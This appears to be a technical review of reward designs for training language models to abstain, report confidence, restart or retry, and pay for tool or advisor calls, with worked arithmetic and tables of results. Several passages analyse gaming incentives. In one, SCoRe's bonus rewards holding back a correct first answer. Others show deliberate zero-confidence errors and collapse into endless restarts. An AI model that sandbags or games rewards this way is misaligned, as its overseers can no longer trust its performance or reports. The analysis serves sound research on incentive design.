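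Across Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched off, stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68 at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, while the option probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80. Confidence on a scale of ten labeled levels predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 0.13. The median gap for the option probabilities was 0.02.

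Such a gap does not prove the claim, because if the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cutoff, its confidence will predict that decision well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's decision, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. Kumaran also reports the original gap in four reasoning models.

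Nobody had trained these models' confidence against correctness as RLCR does. That training raised the ranking score on HotpotQA from 0.54 in the untrained model to 0.69, so stated confidence does not have to remain a measure of commitment. However, the training did not clearly make stated confidence better than token probabilities. In the binary model, the average probability of the answer's tokens had a ranking score of 0.72 on HotpotQA, although it was badly calibrated and scored only 0.60 on unfamiliar data. Neither study ran the two-phase test on a model after RLCR training, so we don't know how much of such a model's stated confidence still reflects commitment.

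The objection also applies to abstain actions. Kumaran's models abstained only 3 to 22 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after correct ones. A model that learns to abstain directly has to improve the same weak judgment.

### Cost, control and risk

A confidence report also takes more tokens to produce, because the model has to finish an answer that the user may never see, whereas an abstaining model can stop at once or partway through its reasoning. On HotpotQA, RLCR responses averaged 249 tokens, against 92 for the binary model. Removing the written analysis cut the RLCR average to 113 but made calibration somewhat worse. A probe like that of Che and colleagues could save these tokens at deployment by stopping generation before the answer begins, but it would then miss any information that the reasoning adds. During training, the full answers help because the model keeps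 training on hard questions that it might otherwise learn to decline.

Someone must also choose the threshold, as with an abstain action, where the rewards set it implicitly and changing it takes a new training run. With a confidence report, a hospital and a trivia app could use the same model with different thresholds. But the formula gives the right threshold only if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time on the questions at hand. Given the errors on unfamiliar data, a developer should first check the confidence against a labeled sample of those questions.

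| | Abstain action | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per declined question | can be a few tokens | a full answer, unless a probe decides first |
| Changing the error penalty | new training, or a penalty in the prompt | new threshold |
| Main requirement | the model learns when to decline | calibrated confidence on the deployed questions |
| Way training can fail | the model declines everything | deliberate errors at zero confidence, if α is too small |

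Damani and colleagues compared the designs by training a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. Its ranking score on HotpotQA was 0.61 and its calibration error was 0.31, both worse than RLCR's. But in the test they did not let the model abstain and asked it for a confidence, which it had never learned to give. A fairer test would compare how many wrong answers each model shows the user at equal coverage, and neither they nor Che and colleagues report that comparison for language models.

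## Rewarding retries and dividing credit between attempts

An abstention ends the attempt, so a developer can give it a fixed reward. A retry's value depends on how likely the next attempt is to succeed, so its reward has to be based on an estimate of that chance. If the retry succeeds, the training algorithm also has to divide the credit between the successful attempt and the failed one before it.

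### How Re² trains a model to start over

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, trained models to abandon a line of reasoning and start again. To study how wrong answers arise, they first took incorrect responses from two models, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each, and let the model continue from there. For most of these responses, continuing from even the first 20% was much less likely to succeed than starting over. Longer responses to the same problem were also less accurate than shorter ones, which suggests that the models used many tokens trying to repair a bad start.

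For each training question, Re² works as follows:

1. The model writes eight full responses.
2. The program cuts each response at a random point between 0% and 80% of its length, which leaves eight prefixes.
3. The model writes eight continuations of every prefix. A continuation ends either in an answer or in a fixed sentence announcing that it is better to redo the question.
4. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A restart earns the estimated chance that a fresh start would succeed.
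5. The algorithm applies GRPO's advantage formula to the eight continuations of each prefix and updates the model only on the continuations.

The cuts give the model practice at deciding what to do partway through both good and bad reasoning. The eight continuations in each group start from the same prefix, so their advantages measure what was best to do next. If the program compared all 64 continuations of a question, correct answers from promising prefixes would lower the advantage of a sensible restart from a hopeless one.

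### What a restart earns

To estimate the chance of success after a restart, the program uses the 56 continuations of the other seven prefixes. The model wrote those prefixes itself, so continuing them gives roughly the same mix of outcomes as starting afresh. Let C be the share of these continuations that end in a correct answer, S the share that restart, and n the maximum number of rounds. The model succeeds in the first round with probability C, reaches the second round with probability S, and so on:

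retry reward = C × (1 + S + S² + … + Sⁿ⁻¹) = C × (1 − Sⁿ) ÷ (1 − S)

Suppose 30% of the other continuations are correct, 50% are wrong and 20% restart, and the model gets at most two rounds. The first round contributes 0.30 and the second 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, so a restart earns 0.36. Since a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, 0.36 is also the answer threshold, and the model should restart when its probability of answering correctly is lower than that.

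Within a group, a restart gets a positive advantage when the share of correct answers among the finished continuations is below the retry reward. For example, with a retry reward of 0.36, one prefix might produce one correct answer, four wrong ones and three restarts. The mean reward is (1 + 3 × 0.36) ÷ 8 = 0.26, and GRPO gives each restart an advantage of +0.31. With two correct answers, three wrong ones and three restarts, the mean rises to 0.385 and each restart's advantage falls to −0.06.

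The estimate is noisy because the 56 continuations share only seven prefixes. Wang and colleagues checked it against the accuracy of 1,024 independent samples per question. The error shrank as they added prefixes or continuations, and was always smaller than the error of a running average over earlier training steps.

### What limits restarts, and what does not

The formula lowers the retry reward when fresh starts mostly end in further restarts, because few of them then reach an answer before the rounds run out. The table varies how often the model restarts and assumes, as in the example, that 37.5% of finished answers are correct. Wang and colleagues trained with five rounds.

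| Share of fresh starts that restart | Retry reward, two rounds | Retry reward, five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

With five rounds, the brake is weak until restarts become very common. GRPO's normalization can then cancel it, because normalization moves the threshold for answering to one half when answers are rare, as it also does under an error penalty. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right should answer when a restart earns only 0.08. But in a group with one answer and seven restarts, the expected advantage of answering is −1.06, compared with +0.19 under a mean baseline.

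The reward also doesn't penalize restarts. It is the same whether the model gives up after 100 tokens or after 6,000, and the same for the fourth restart as for the first. So if a question has even a small chance of success, restarting beats finishing a hopeless attempt. In a group that contains only wrong answers and restarts, a restart is always reinforced if at least one of the other continuations was correct. Under GRPO, two restarts among six wrong answers each get an advantage of +1.73, whether the reward for restarting is 0.36 or 0.02.

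The training records fit this analysis. On Qwen2.5-14B, restarts rose sharply in the first 20 steps and then gradually declined, so the model did not collapse into restarting in general. But on the hardest questions, groups in which every answer was wrong turned into groups in which every answer was a restart. Such groups produce no update, so the model can't learn from them to stop restarting.

### Adding a cost per retry

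A developer can discourage needless restarts by deducting a cost d each time the model begins a new round. The calculation needs only one change:

1. Each new round succeeds with probability C and costs d, so it adds C − d on average.
2. The expected number of rounds after a restart is 1 + S + … + Sⁿ⁻¹, as before.
3. The retry reward is therefore (C − d) × (1 − Sⁿ) ÷ (1 − S).

In the example, a restart leads to 1.2 rounds on average, so a penalty of 0.05 per round lowers its reward by 0.06. The table compares the example with a hard question on which 2% of fresh starts are correct, 78% are wrong and 20% restart.

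| Cost per retry | Retry reward, example question | Retry reward, hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.036 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.096 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.336 |

On the example question, a retry penalty of 0.05 means that the model should finish any attempt with more than a 30% chance of success, instead of the previous 36%. On the hard question, restarting becomes worse than giving a wrong answer. A retry is never worthwhile when the penalty exceeds the chance that a fresh start succeeds, so the developer can read the penalty as the lowest success rate that justifies another attempt.

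Under GRPO, the change can be abrupt. In a group of six wrong answers and two restarts on the hard question, a restart penalty of 0.05 moves each restart's advantage from +1.73 to −1.73. GRPO can also turn a small penalty into a large one on questions the model nearly always solves, as shown earlier. Using only a mean baseline avoids both effects.

The retry penalty stops the endless restarting, but the model still has an incentive to guess because a wrong answer earns 0. To prevent this, the developer would have to add an error penalty and let the model abstain. With an error penalty of 1 and no retry penalty, each round on the example question would earn 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average, so abstaining immediately would earn more than either retrying or finishing a weak attempt. Wang and colleagues tested neither a retry penalty nor an abstention option.

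### What Re² achieved

Before training, the models restarted in about 0.5% of cases, even though the prompt explained the option. Training raised this to over 30% without any supervised examples. Each step produced about 2,000 continuations, so even the initial rate gave the models around ten restarts per step to learn from. A single restart among seven wrong answers also gets the highest possible advantage, which may explain why the behavior spread within 20 steps.

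Wang and colleagues compared Re² with DAPO on mathematics problems, letting each method generate about the same number of tokens during training. They averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Average, DAPO | Average, Re² | AIME 2025, DAPO | AIME 2025, Re² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 47.5% | 10.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.4% | 52.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% |
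| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.8% | 32.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 47.4% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.9% | 60.5% | 26.5% | 29.6% |

Re² scored higher on average for every model, and its gains were larger than the reported error margins on most benchmarks. Generating the prefixes first made each round of sampling about 11% slower, but Re² still scored higher at equal training time.

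This comparison does not control for the number of tokens used at test time. The DAPO model made one attempt at each problem, while the Re² model could restart without limit until it gave an answer. If it restarted 30% of the time on every problem, it would need 1.4 attempts on average. But restarts cluster on hard problems, and a problem with a 90% restart rate takes ten attempts on average. Part of the gain therefore comes from having extra attempts and a way to discard bad ones, which would help any model.

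A fairer test gave both models the same number of samples, counted each restart as a sample, and took a majority vote among the answers. With few samples, Re² was sometimes less accurate than DAPO because many of its samples contained no answer. Above 64 samples, it was consistently more accurate, and it kept improving after DAPO had levelled off. On AIME 2025, Re² also used tokens more efficiently than GRPO and two methods designed to shorten or stop poor reasoning. Restarting therefore seems worthwhile when the user is willing to use a lot of computation on a problem, but less clearly so for a single quick answer.

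Decisions about whether to restart also appear to improve during training. In the examples the researchers inspected, early restarts followed superficial signs, such as a response about to run out of space, while later ones depended more on whether the approach was sound.

### When a failed check triggers the retry

In the second design, a program rather than the model decides whether to retry. The program checks each answer and, if it is wrong, marks it wrong and prompts the model for another attempt. The failed attempt stays in the context, so the model can avoid repeating it.

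The simplest reward gives the whole sequence 1 if any attempt succeeds, and every token in it gets the same advantage. Suppose each of the eight rollouts in a group allows two attempts. Three succeed on the first attempt, two fail and then succeed, and three fail twice. Five sequences then get a reward of 1 and three get 0. ReAPO, the method of Dao and colleagues, instead scores each of the 13 attempts separately, and five of them are correct. The table shows the GRPO advantages under both schemes.

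| Rollout | One advantage per sequence: first attempt | Retry | One advantage per attempt: first attempt | Retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | +0.77 | none | +1.26 | none |
| Wrong, then correct | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.79 | +1.26 |
| Wrong twice | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.79 | −0.79 |

If training assigns one advantage to each whole sequence, it reinforces the two failed attempts before a successful retry exactly as much as the attempts that were correct the first time.

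The five failed first attempts in this group still get a negative advantage on average under the first scheme, about −0.46, because three of them were not followed by a successful retry. How strongly training favors being right the first time depends on how often retries succeed. A correct first attempt earns 1, while a wrong one earns, on average, the probability that the retry succeeds. If retries succeed 30% of the time, a correct first attempt is worth 0.7 more than a wrong one. If they succeed 90% of the time, it is worth only 0.1 more, so there is little incentive to improve the first answer. This objective makes sense if users will also have a checker and a second attempt, but it is a poor one if they will see only the first answer.

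### Earlier rewards for self-correction

Some rewards give the model a reason to get the first answer wrong. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method called SCoRe to train models to correct themselves. As Dao and colleagues describe it, the model always writes a second answer, without being told whether the first was right. The second answer earns its own reward plus a progress bonus of α times the improvement over the first answer. Dao and colleagues reproduced the method with α = 10, the original setting for mathematics.

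| First answer | Second answer | Total reward | With α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1 + α | 11 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1 − α | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus strongly discourages the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. But whenever α is greater than 1, correcting a wrong answer earns more than answering correctly both times. If the algorithm also credits this total reward to the first answer, a model can gain by holding back the correct answer until the second attempt. This incentive follows from the arithmetic, but Dao and colleagues do not report that any model behaved this way. Crediting the bonus only to the tokens of the second answer would remove the incentive.

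SCoRe also has a preliminary training stage that improves the second answer, while a KL penalty limits how far the first can deteriorate by keeping it close to the original model's. Dao and colleagues left this stage out of their reproduction, so its results are only weak evidence about the full method. The reproduction's second answers were less accurate on average than ReAPO's first answers.

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal and colleagues, 2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, only the tokens of the reflection receive the reward, so training doesn't reinforce the failed attempt or directly reinforce the successful one.

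In *R³L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced this method with mixed results. On GSM8K, it scored 67% to GRPO's 47% with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but 77% to GRPO's 85% with the 7B model. Rewarding reflection may help mainly when the model rarely succeeds without it.

### Deriving ReAPO from the number of failures

Dao and colleagues start with the explicit goal of minimizing the expected number of failed attempts before the first success. Reinforcement learning theory calls this a stochastic shortest path problem. Each failed attempt adds a penalty of 1 and leads to another attempt, and a correct answer ends the path.

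For attempt number m, let qₘ be its chance of success if the model reaches it, aₘ the chance that the model reaches it, and fₘ the expected number of further attempts if it fails. The fastest way to reduce the expected number of failures is then to move the model's parameters in the direction

sum over m of aₘ × fₘ × ∇qₘ

where ∇qₘ is the slope of the success chance. Improving an attempt matters more if the model reaches it often and if failing there would lead to many more attempts.

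Suppose the first attempt succeeds 60% of the time and every later attempt 30% of the time. After any failure, the model needs 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33 more attempts on average. Raising the first attempt's success chance by one percentage point therefore prevents 0.033 failures on average. The same improvement to the second attempt prevents only 0.013, because the model reaches that attempt 40% of the time. The goal favors a better first answer, which is what most users see, while still giving the model something to learn from a retry.

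Two simplifying assumptions turn this into a practical reward:

- **Only the fact of failure matters.** The chance that the next attempt succeeds depends on how many attempts have failed, and the content of those attempts makes no difference.
- **Every failure is equally costly.** The number of further attempts, fₘ, is the same for every m.

Under the second assumption, fₘ is a common factor that only rescales the update. Dao and colleagues prove that it is then enough to weight each attempt's tokens by that attempt's own reward, 1 or 0. A failed attempt does not need to receive credit for a successful retry that follows it.

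Neither assumption is quite realistic. The model is shown its failed answer because the content may help, so Dao and colleagues call the first assumption overly conservative. The second holds in the example above, where every attempt after the first has the same chance of success, but it fails when attempts are limited to two, as they were in most of the experiments. If we count failures only up to that limit, a failed first attempt counts as 1.7 expected failures (itself plus a 70% chance of another), while a failed second attempt counts as 1. The exact calculation would therefore put more weight on the first attempt than ReAPO does.

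ReAPO also subtracts the mean reward of all attempts in the group and divides by the standard deviation, although its derivation uses raw rewards. The mean combines first attempts with retries, where the model has more information. On a multiple-choice question with four options, learning that one answer is wrong raises the success rate of a random guess from 25% to 33%. Dao and colleagues warn that the model could then gain by eliminating options rather than by reasoning better.

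The choice of goal also affects which attempt improves. Dao and colleagues discuss a related method by Ildiz and colleagues (2026), which also gives each attempt its own credit but maximizes the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. On MATH, the method's weighting improved second attempts, while a simpler version without it did better on first attempts.

### ReAPO's first-attempt results

Dao and colleagues scored only the first answer and gave no feedback at test time, so a gain means that training with retries made the model better at answering without retries. They sampled 16 rollouts per question, each with up to two attempts under a shared token limit. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

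| Model | Untrained | GRPO | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, seven training runs | 14.1% | 21.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, three training runs | 19.0% | 28.8% | 31.0% |

The gains are modest but consistent across benchmarks. However, ReAPO's retries add generated text to each training step, so the comparison does not control for compute.

The best matched comparison used Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics, with eight training runs. Dao and colleagues gave GRPO either twice as many rollouts per question or twice as many training steps. ReAPO ended with higher accuracy than both, and it reached their best accuracy with 39% and 31% fewer generated tokens, respectively. For the 1.7B model, they ran each setting only once:

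| Method | Average, 4,096-token limit | Average, 8,192-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| GRPO, twice the rollouts | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| ReAPO, two attempts | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| ReAPO, three attempts | 22.0% | 23.5% |

At the lower limit, GRPO matched ReAPO when its rollouts were doubled, though ReAPO still needed about 20% to 30% fewer tokens. At the higher limit, ReAPO was ahead by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs, since this GRPO run was almost a point below the average of seven. For the 1.7B model, the evidence that ReAPO saves compute is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

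Dao and colleagues also tested the division of credit by keeping the retries but giving the whole sequence a single reward, as in an earlier method by Chung and colleagues (2025). The 0.6B model's first-attempt accuracy was lower than with ReAPO. In another test, the model retried even after a correct answer, which used more tokens and lowered accuracy. The wording of the retry prompt hardly mattered, and a plain "Try again" worked about as well as a request to reflect.

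Because ReAPO's sequences were longer, more than half of the 4B model's rollouts hit the token limit near the end of training, compared with under 10% for GRPO. A long failed attempt can leave too little room for the retry. Accuracy declined after about 600 steps with both methods, more sharply with ReAPO. The results above come from step 500. A separate token limit for each attempt might help, but Dao and colleagues did not test one.

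### Retrying from the point of failure

In a task with many steps, one bad step can make a mostly correct attempt fail. R³L, by Shi and colleagues, therefore restarts from the step where the error began. The model reads its finished attempt and the environment's feedback, diagnoses the error, and identifies that step. It then continues from there with the diagnosis as guidance. The training data omit the guidance so the model learns to take the better step without it.

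The failed attempt and its retry share everything before that step, and R³L excludes the shared part from the update. It also multiplies positive advantages by three so that many failures don't outweigh a few successes.

Shi and colleagues varied the number of retries on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each group had eight rollouts in total.

| Rollouts in the group | Success rate |
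|---|---|
| 8 first attempts, no retries | 0.807 |
| 4 first attempts, one retry of each | 0.928 |
| 4 first attempts, two successive retries of two of them | 0.913 |
| 4 first attempts, four successive retries of one of them | 0.896 |

One retry per first attempt did best. Every version with retries had four retries in total, so the experiment compared ways of distributing a fixed number. The result suggests that retrying several different failures is more useful than retrying the same one repeatedly. The experiment did not test whether a second retry would help if the developer added rollouts for it.

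The gain from 0.807 to 0.928 may also overstate the effect of retrying. GRPO with amplified advantages scored 0.807, and ordinary GRPO scored 0.720. But when Shi and colleagues removed reflection and retries from R³L, the model still scored 0.894, only 0.034 below the full method. They do not explain why this is higher than 0.807. One possible reason is that R³L also drops GRPO's KL penalty and clipping. Scores also vary for other reasons, since GRPO scored 0.780 rather than 0.720 in another comparison with the same model and group size. The three versions with retries differ from each other by less than that 0.06.

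Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, use a similar restart but divide the credit differently. Their method, PivoARL, credits the steps before the error with contributing to the retry's success. Those steps receive their own return plus 0.6 times the retry's return, while the step with the error and all later steps receive only their own return. If a ten-step attempt goes wrong at step seven and the retry succeeds with a return of 1, steps one to six each gain 0.6 and steps seven to ten gain nothing.

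To test this rule, Guo and colleagues credited the retry's success to the failed steps as well. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved within three attempts.

| Credit from a successful retry | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to steps before the error | 94.5% | 100% | 78.1% |
| To all steps of the failed attempt | 91.8% | 95.9% | 54.6% |

In PivoARL's test, giving failed steps part of the reward for their correction hurt performance most on Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game. In R³L, including the steps shared by the failed attempt and the retry in the update lowered success on ALFWorld only from 0.928 to 0.914. R³L scores the two attempts separately, so the mistake gets none of the retry's reward, and updates to the shared steps partly cancel.

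## Pricing calls to tools, experts and stronger models

A reward based only on correct answers does not penalize calls to a search engine, an expert or a stronger model, even though each call takes time and costs the developer money. Many training methods therefore subtract a penalty for calls, and the size of this penalty determines how unsure the model should be before making one.

### When a call is worth its price

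Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Let p be the model's chance of success alone, h its chance of success with the helper, and k the price of a call. Answering alone earns p on average and calling earns h − k, so calling is better when

h − k > p

The price of a call, k, should equal its real cost divided by the value of a correct answer. If a call costs 2 cents and a correct answer is worth 10 cents to the developer, k should be 0.2.

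For example, a model might face equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. On its own, it solves 80% of the easy ones, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones. With the helper, it solves 95% of each kind. The last column subtracts the real cost of 0.2 per call, regardless of the price used in the reward.

| Price in the reward | Call when own chance is below | Calls on | Accuracy | Accuracy minus real cost |
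|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | all questions | 95% | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | medium and hard questions | 90% | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0 | no questions | 47% | 0.47 |

A price of 0.05 is too low because the model also calls on easy questions, where the helper adds only 0.15 correct answers per call and each call actually costs 0.2. If the price is 0.95, it is too high for the model to ever call, so the model guesses on the hard questions even though nine out of ten of those guesses are wrong.

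An error penalty λ makes a success worth 1 + λ more than a failure, so the condition for calling becomes

(1 + λ) × (h − p) > k

With λ = 1 and a price of 0.2, the model should call whenever its own chance of being right is below 0.85, which again includes the easy questions. A developer who introduces an error penalty without raising the price should therefore expect more calls. If the model can also abstain, the penalty stops it from guessing on hard questions. At a price of 0.95, the model earns −0.8 for guessing on a hard question, −0.05 for calling and 0 for abstaining.

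The value h is the model's chance of success after the call, which can be much lower than the helper's own accuracy. Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, gave small models access to a stronger advisor without training them to use it. Many of the models' questions left out necessary information, and calling the advisor often lowered their accuracy. When h is below p, a call is not worthwhile even if the reward doesn't penalize it.

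### Four ways to charge

| Design | Reward after one call | Calling is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per call | success − k | h − k > p |
| Price per token or dollar | success − rate × tokens | h − rate × tokens > p |
| Price charged only on success | success × (1 − k) | h × (1 − k) > p |
| Limit on the number of calls | success | h > p, until the limit |

A price per token follows the actual bill, whereas a fixed price is the same for a short hint and a full solution. Kim and colleagues price each token of the advisor's reply at six times a token in the question. A 100-token question then costs 3,100 units with a 500-token reply and 12,100 with a 2,000-token reply, which gives the model an incentive to ask for shorter replies.

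If the developer penalizes calls only in successful episodes, the model loses no reward for calling in episodes that fail. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, a helper raises the chance of success from 2% to 10%, and the penalty for a call is 0.2. Without a call, the expected reward is 0.02. If the penalty always applies, calling lowers the expected reward to 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the model should not call. If the penalty applies only on success, calling raises the expected reward to 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, so the model learns to spend money on questions it will probably get wrong even with help.

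But a fixed penalty per call can have the opposite fault under GRPO, which enlarges small call penalties just as it enlarges small retry penalties. Suppose a model cannot solve a question alone, 20% of its calls succeed, and each call subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Calling raises the expected reward by 0.1, so training should favor it. But if four of eight rollouts call, all four fail in 41% of groups. The rewards in those groups differ only by the penalty, and GRPO gives every call an advantage of −1. Averaged over all groups, the advantage of calling is −0.22, compared with +0.05 under a mean baseline. Applying the penalty only to successful calls avoids this, because a group in which every rollout fails then produces no update.

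A limit on calls caps the cost of each question but gives the model no reason to make fewer calls than the limit allows. Several of the systems described below combine a limit with a penalty for each call.

### Rewards that reduce tool calls

Models often make calls they don't need. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and 27B at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools, and judged that 68% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. But an increase in calls isn't always wasteful. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average from below one call per response to about one, and accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, also rose.

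Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, describe their method as the first to optimize tool efficiency explicitly through reinforcement learning. They multiply the reward for correctness by a coefficient that favors fewer calls, so a wrong answer that earns 0 gains nothing from making fewer calls. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to use web search or run code. They report up to 73.1% fewer calls, with accuracy they describe as comparable, and a rise of up to 229.4% in "tool productivity". This measure is the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, so it can rise while accuracy falls. For example, a model with 60% accuracy and two calls per question scores 0.30, while one with 45% accuracy and one call per question scores 0.45.

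*AdaTIR* (2026) disputes that OTC preserves accuracy and reports losses, including one of 14.2%. However, it gives both one and three as the call limit for the OTC results, so it is unclear whether the comparison is fair. AdaTIR's method and the penalty in *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) both adapt to the difficulty of the problem. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims against figures, uses the OTC efficiency term and tests the effect of removing it.

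| Method | Compared with | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | training for correctness | up to 73% fewer | "comparable" |
| ToolSciVer | same reward without the efficiency term | 1.05 → 0.74 per question | +4.2 and +5.1 points on two test sets |
| AdaTIR, on AIME 2024 | its baseline | 44% fewer | +6.6 points |
| Learning When Not to Act | GRPO, three models | 18–25% fewer | 7–10% higher |

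ToolSciVer provides the cleanest evidence, because only the efficiency term differed between its two versions. The test prompt encouraged tool use, so there were probably more unnecessary calls to remove. AdaTIR's gain is about two of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

### Choosing the number of calls to charge for

A question that requires four searches should not incur a larger penalty than one that requires none. Many methods therefore penalize only the calls above a reference number. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) derives this number from a known solution, allowing some slack, and gives a reward of 1 for making no call when a question needs none. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes every search on questions that need none. On other questions, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest that led to a correct answer in the same group. It applies these penalties only to fully correct answers, so that training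 does not suppress searching before the model has learned to search well.

*LightSearcher* (2025) measures excess calls on each question against the fewest that have led to a good answer at any point in training. This minimum can only fall, so after one lucky guess without a search, it stays at zero and every later search on that question counts as excess.

*StepSearch* (2025) penalizes repetition, measured as the share of retrieved documents that earlier searches had already returned, but not the number of calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus for more calls, up to 30, because its searches may need many different wordings. The model gets the bonus only if its answer earns some reward, since it could otherwise collect the bonus through pointless searches.

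Ye and colleagues fix the reference number before training. A judge model reduces a known successful attempt to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget for that task. The judge also lists the evidence the task requires. The reward for a correct answer is then

1 + 0.5 × tanh(g × (1 − u))

where u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of required evidence that the model never found. Repeated calls count twice. The tanh function keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5, and g sets how steeply it falls as calls increase. With a budget of three calls and g = 1, some rewards are:

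| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, one call that finds all the evidence | 1.29 |
| Correct, three calls that find all the evidence | 1.00 |
| Correct, six calls that find all the evidence | 0.62 |
| Correct, no calls and no evidence | 1.00 |
| Wrong, no calls and no evidence | 0 |

A lucky guess earns no more reward than an answer that used the whole budget. A wrong answer earns partial credit for evidence, but always less than a correct answer.

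This design aims to prevent a collapse into never making calls, which is much like the collapse into total abstention. Once no rollout in a group makes a call, the price no longer distinguishes between rollouts, and none of them shows that a call would have helped. A 27B model that Ye and colleagues trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted toward this state partway through training. Their own method adds the known successful attempt to every group. That attempt's advantage is never negative, and it becomes positive if most of the model's rollouts fail, which pulls the model back toward using tools. None of their three CARE-PO models stopped calling tools.

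Each model was also trained with two reward curves, selected by a tag in the prompt. The "low effort" curve is steeper than the "high effort" curve, so a call near the budget lowers the reward 2.25 times as much. On GAIA, five of the six combinations of model size and tag solved more tasks than the untrained model with fewer calls, and the sixth matched its success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other question sets, the 9B model lost accuracy under both tags, while the 4B and 27B models maintained or improved theirs.

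### A bounded penalty for repeated checking

*RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to control robots through tool calls. Some calls only gather information, such as an object's location, and others move the robot. The model can keep querying without ever moving the robot, so the reward for completing the task includes a penalty for doing this for too long. The penalty is capped, which matters because episodes can last up to 200 calls. Without a cap, a penalty of 0.01 per query would subtract 1.5 points after 150 queries, and a slow success would score lower than an immediate failure.

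The algorithm uses a mean baseline without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small penalty stays small. The program subtracts a separate penalty for invalid calls only from the responses that contain them. It skips a task in the next sampling cycle if every rollout succeeds, and drops a task after two groups in which every rollout fails. Rewards in groups of either kind differ little or not at all, so skipping and dropping these tasks also avoids many updates in which the penalty would be the main signal.

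On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, reinforcement learning cut the share of repetitive calls from about 10% to under 3% and raised the success rate from 31.2% to 44.0%. On episodes that the model solved both before and after this training, it needed about a third fewer calls. These figures compare a model trained on demonstrations with the same model after reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

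### A small model that consults a larger one

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics and coding problems with at most one question to a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The larger model sees only the question. Training has three stages, all with GRPO:

1. **Whether to ask.** The small model first attempts each problem 16 times alone. Problems it solves at most 12 times count as needing help. It then earns 1 for asking on those problems or for not asking on the others, and 0 otherwise.
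2. **How to ask.** A second small model learns to write the question, together with an instruction about the length of the reply. It earns 1 only if the question is complete, the reply stays within a token limit, and the final answer is correct.
3. **Using the advice.** Text written after the call earns a reward for a correct final answer. Text before the call mainly earns the reward from the first stage, because rewarding only correctness there can lead the model to ask too often.

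The first stage rewards asking when the model's own chance of success is at most 12/16, or 0.75. A penalty of 0.2 for asking would produce the same cutoff if the advisor raised that chance to 95%. But the label doesn't depend on whether the advisor can help, so the first stage rewards asking even when neither model can solve the problem. Training applies the token budget as a limit on the reply, with no penalty for a reply just under it.

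Before training, the small model asked for help less often on harder problems. After training, it asked on about 20% of the mathematics problems in MATH500 and 85% of the harder AIME problems. In coding, it learned to write a draft program before asking. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model is better at judging a finished draft than at predicting beforehand whether it will succeed.

They report most results as curves of accuracy against cost, on which their method generally beats systems that choose one model per problem. A side experiment provides exact figures. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with invented passwords added to the prompts, the results were:

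| System | Accuracy | Advisor cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 10.0% | 0 |
| Large model alone | 40.4% | 31,497 |
| Small model with advisor | 34.8% | 5,059 |

The small model with advice made up about four fifths of the difference for 16% of the cost. That cost includes only the large model's tokens, not the computation of the two small models.

### A fixed price per consultation, without a policy gradient

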